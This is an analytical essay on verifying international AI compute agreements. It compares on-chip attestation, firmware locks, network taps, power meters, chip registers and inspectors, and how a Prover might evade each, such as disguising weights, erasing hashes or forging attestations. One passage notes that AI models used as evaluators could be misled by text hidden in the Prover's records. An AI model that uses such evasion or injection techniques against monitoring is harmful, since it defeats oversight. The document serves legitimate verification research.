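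Running the hash on the chip's main processor provides no guarantee of its own, but it saves time. If a small security processor did the hashing instead, at 100 megabytes per second, each snapshot of a chip's 8 gigabytes of weights would take 80 seconds, and the laboratory's run would last about 74% longer. Taking snapshots every 100 days instead of every ten would reduce the delay to about 7%. But only 26% of the chips would have logged a snapshot after 30 days, compared with 95% before, so inspectors would have to examine about 3.7 times as many chips. The Verifier can therefore make up for slower hardware with more inspections.

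Without protected storage, the Prover could erase the hashes. A witness can replace the storage if the chip sends the witness each signed hash and, as Shavit suggests, cannot resume work until the witness confirms receipt. The chip then needs a signing key and a network connection, so a data center with no outside connection would still need protected storage.

Three functions are therefore hard for a Verifier to replace from outside: the firmware lock, the interrupts and memory access. The chip also needs either protected storage or a signing key and a witness. These functions are few, but their code may be long, because the firmware has to find the weights in memory even if the Prover has disguised them.

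### What different rules require

Negotiators can also reduce the need for trusted hardware by choosing a simpler rule. Baker and colleagues point out that a limit on how much computing power each party owns requires no information about how anyone uses that power. For example, 3,000 H100s at full speed can perform about 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. A limit of 3,000 per owner would therefore keep each owner below 10²⁶ FLOP a year, and inspectors would only have to count chips. But the limit would also restrict companies that only serve finished models, and several owners could still pool their chips.

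Rules that require a company to do something are easier to verify than prohibitions. If a developer must run a certain safety test on every model it releases, the Verifier needs evidence that the test took place, but does not have to account for the developer's other work.

The table lists the minimum trusted functionality that current proposals require for five kinds of rule. "Demonstrated" means that someone has tested the method, "designed" means that there is a detailed proposal, and "conjectured" means that the method depends on something nobody has shown. Every kind of rule except the one on training data also requires a complete register of chips.

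| What the Verifier wants to know | Trusted inside the AI chip | Trusted outside it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are in approved places | Nothing for visits, a signing key for remote checks | Inspectors, or servers in known places | Designed |
| Total compute is below a limit | Nothing | Power meters, and a site for replaying samples of declared work | Designed; sufficient precision conjectured |
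| Chips do only inference | Nothing | Current sensors, or limits on network speed | Demonstrated on a few chips; conjectured for large clusters |
| A given model was trained on the declared data | Nothing | A site where both sides accept the test results | Demonstrated for large discrepancies in small models |
| Every large run has a true transcript | Firmware lock, interrupts, memory access, and storage or a signing key | Inspectors and a replay site | Logging designed; resistance to forgery conjectured |

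The power meter is the simplest device in the table, but it cannot verify a compute limit by itself. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes a perfect meter whose readings nobody can falsify. Even then, the Verifier sees only total power, not the energy per operation, the power the machines use for other purposes, or how operations are split between declared and hidden work. The paper also has to assume that the declared work took place, which the Verifier would confirm by other means, such as replays.

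The current sensor depends on an honest recording of the permitted work, but omissions from it are at least easy to notice. When *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* left out idle periods, the monitor later raised an alarm during 99.97% of the declared idle time, which would give the operator a strong incentive to correct the recording.

The check in the training-data row requires nothing inside the chip because it applies to a model that the Prover has handed over. The Verifier needs the evidence in the last row to show that the Prover has no second, secret model. Taps inside the training cluster might replace the on-chip functions in that row, but nobody has demonstrated a way to verify a whole training run from the traffic they capture.

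### Whether rivals need chips that both trust

Cankaya prefers paired devices to chips that two rival states both trust, and would not trust any chip, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it had made and assembled it at home. Cankaya also wants the system to work with existing AI chips, cost less than 10% (ideally less than 1%) of what those chips cost, and take weeks or months to deploy.

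Cankaya argues that securing the supply of sophisticated signal processors takes years, even for one side's own use. This also counts against the proposed taps, because each needs an optical receiver with such a processor to turn light into bits. To address this, Cankaya proposes building each tap from several devices with different suppliers and comparing their outputs. This makes a hidden fault more likely to be noticed, but it does not prove that any device is sound.

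Advocates of hardware guarantees see precision as the main advantage. Baker and colleagues agree that features inside the chip give the most direct view of its code and data, because outside devices have to infer what the chip did. Petrie and colleagues describe a guarantee processor that could block the exact operation that would take a training run over its limit, even if that run combined the results of earlier ones. Aarne and Petrie argue that a data center that recorded nearly all its work this way could also show that it did no significant forbidden work. The Verifier could then check that every published model came from a recorded run. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that these records would not cover data centers without the device, and the check on published models would miss a secret, unpublished one.

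Another argument for automated hardware is that it would be less of a burden once installed. Nine of the 25 design goals Petrie and Aarne set for flexHEG concern the burden on developers, such as extra power use, false alarms and delays to their work. Cankaya's system needs guards and continuous monitoring at each site, as well as storage for the Prover's records.

Cankaya's system can also require much more computing if a government does not trust even the AI chips that its own side supplies for replays. The government could imitate an AI chip's calculations on simpler processors that it does trust, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computing as the original work. That could be acceptable for customers' requests. Checking 10,400 of the 115 billion groups of packets that a 100,000-chip cluster sends each day would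 take about 0.1% as much computing as the cluster does, or somewhat more because each check replays a whole request. For training, however, replaying just 300 steps of a million-step run would take three times as much computing as the entire run. Cankaya's design therefore depends on using untrusted AI chips for training replays and hiding the expected result from them.

On-chip security would also be useful without a treaty. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can verify, so that an operator could prove how secure a whole data center is. Customers and regulators would benefit, and many of the parts already exist. But Aarne notes that governments can't require such a system, or agree on it with others, until precise standards define it. Gloria Z adds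 that companies such as Apple and Google already use TEEs to offer private AI services, which increases the commercial pressure to fix security flaws.

Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's TEEs and roots of trust. They also report that leading AI chips lack the separate, security-only region that experts recommend. Gloria Z thinks effort and outside testing can fix most such problems, but is less sure they can fix the manufacturer's control over keys. Anyone who can certify a key can produce valid attestations without having the chip.

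The two camps are closer than they seem. Baker and colleagues classify flexHEG as a kind of network tap, because the guarantee processor sits outside the AI chip, and everyone wants the security device to be simple. They disagree mainly about whether both sides should have to trust the same processor. If so, somebody must show that the finished device matches its published design. No accepted method can do this for complex chips, so Cankaya's skepticism is convincing for the next few years. It is a weaker reason to stop research on a simple guarantee processor, since a method may be found and the device would be useful where trust is higher.

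### Three cases

On-chip security has the advantage in domestic regulation because a government can usually rely on the chipmaker more than a rival state could, and it can punish companies that tamper with the hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest that cloud providers could act as trusted intermediaries. For companies that rent their chips, the provider's records and ordinary attestation might be enough, with occasional visits to check them. Companies that own their data centers would need more inspections. Three sets of evaluation computers would be excessive for most domestic regulation, though a government that regulates companies using foreign chips might want at least one independent check.

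If two rival states needed an agreement within a year, they would have to use the chips they already had. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new hardware would take at least 3.7 years to displace the old. Scher and Thiergart think that limiting communication between groups of, say, 128 chips may be one of the most effective options at short notice. It uses existing technology and requires little access to the Prover's work. The two states could combine it with chip counts, interviews and whistleblower programs, and add Cankaya's devices as they became available. But nobody has built a working version of the gateway or the complete evaluation system, so deployment within months is still only a goal. The first agreement would probably need a blunt rule, such as a halt to large training runs, because the parties could not yet verify full transcripts.

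A lasting treaty would allow time to test better hardware, but it would also need more precise monitoring. Barnett cites a low estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years the same undeclared chips could produce abilities that would have taken 81 times as much compute at the start. A margin of error that was harmless at first could then hide a dangerous model. Baker and colleagues think secure on-chip features may become feasible over such a period, after states have started with methods that are ready sooner.

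It would be best to begin with outside devices and add records from the chips as a second source. If the Prover can influence the chipmaker, the Verifier should trust the chips' records less than the outside devices. A mismatch between a chip's record and a network tap's would be strong evidence of a problem, but a match would add little, because a compromised chip could have produced the record the Prover wanted. Guarantee processors could do more of the work if each side found a way to check the other's processors.

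### Where the trust goes

A system without mutually trusted chips still needs people whom both sides trust. In Cankaya's design, someone has to continuously monitor who enters the data center, which devices they touch, the cabling and the outer perimeter. Inspectors also examine random samples of the optical parts. A corrupt inspector could overlook a hidden cable or steal secrets, so Cankaya suggests mixed teams whose members watch each other. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the host country accompany the inspectors at all times. On-chip monitoring also requires inspectors, because someone has to check the chips for evidence of tampering.

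The chip register moves trust to the people who count chips at the factories and record each sale. Two states could each keep a copy of the register, but both would still have to trust the original counts and the international consortium that Shavit would make responsible for them.

Cankaya keeps the taps simple by moving most of the complicated software to the evaluation site. Programs there check whether the recorded work was allowed, and Cankaya expects some of them to be AI models, which a Prover might mislead with text hidden in its records. Both sides would have to agree on these programs and on how to update them. An evaluation site in each data center would keep the Prover's data there but create more places where secrets could leak, while a shared site would require moving the data. Cankaya has not settled who would operate the equipment that feeds data into the site, or where the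 Verifier's end of the connection would be. In a system based on attestation, the parties would instead have to trust whoever certifies the chips' keys and approves their firmware.
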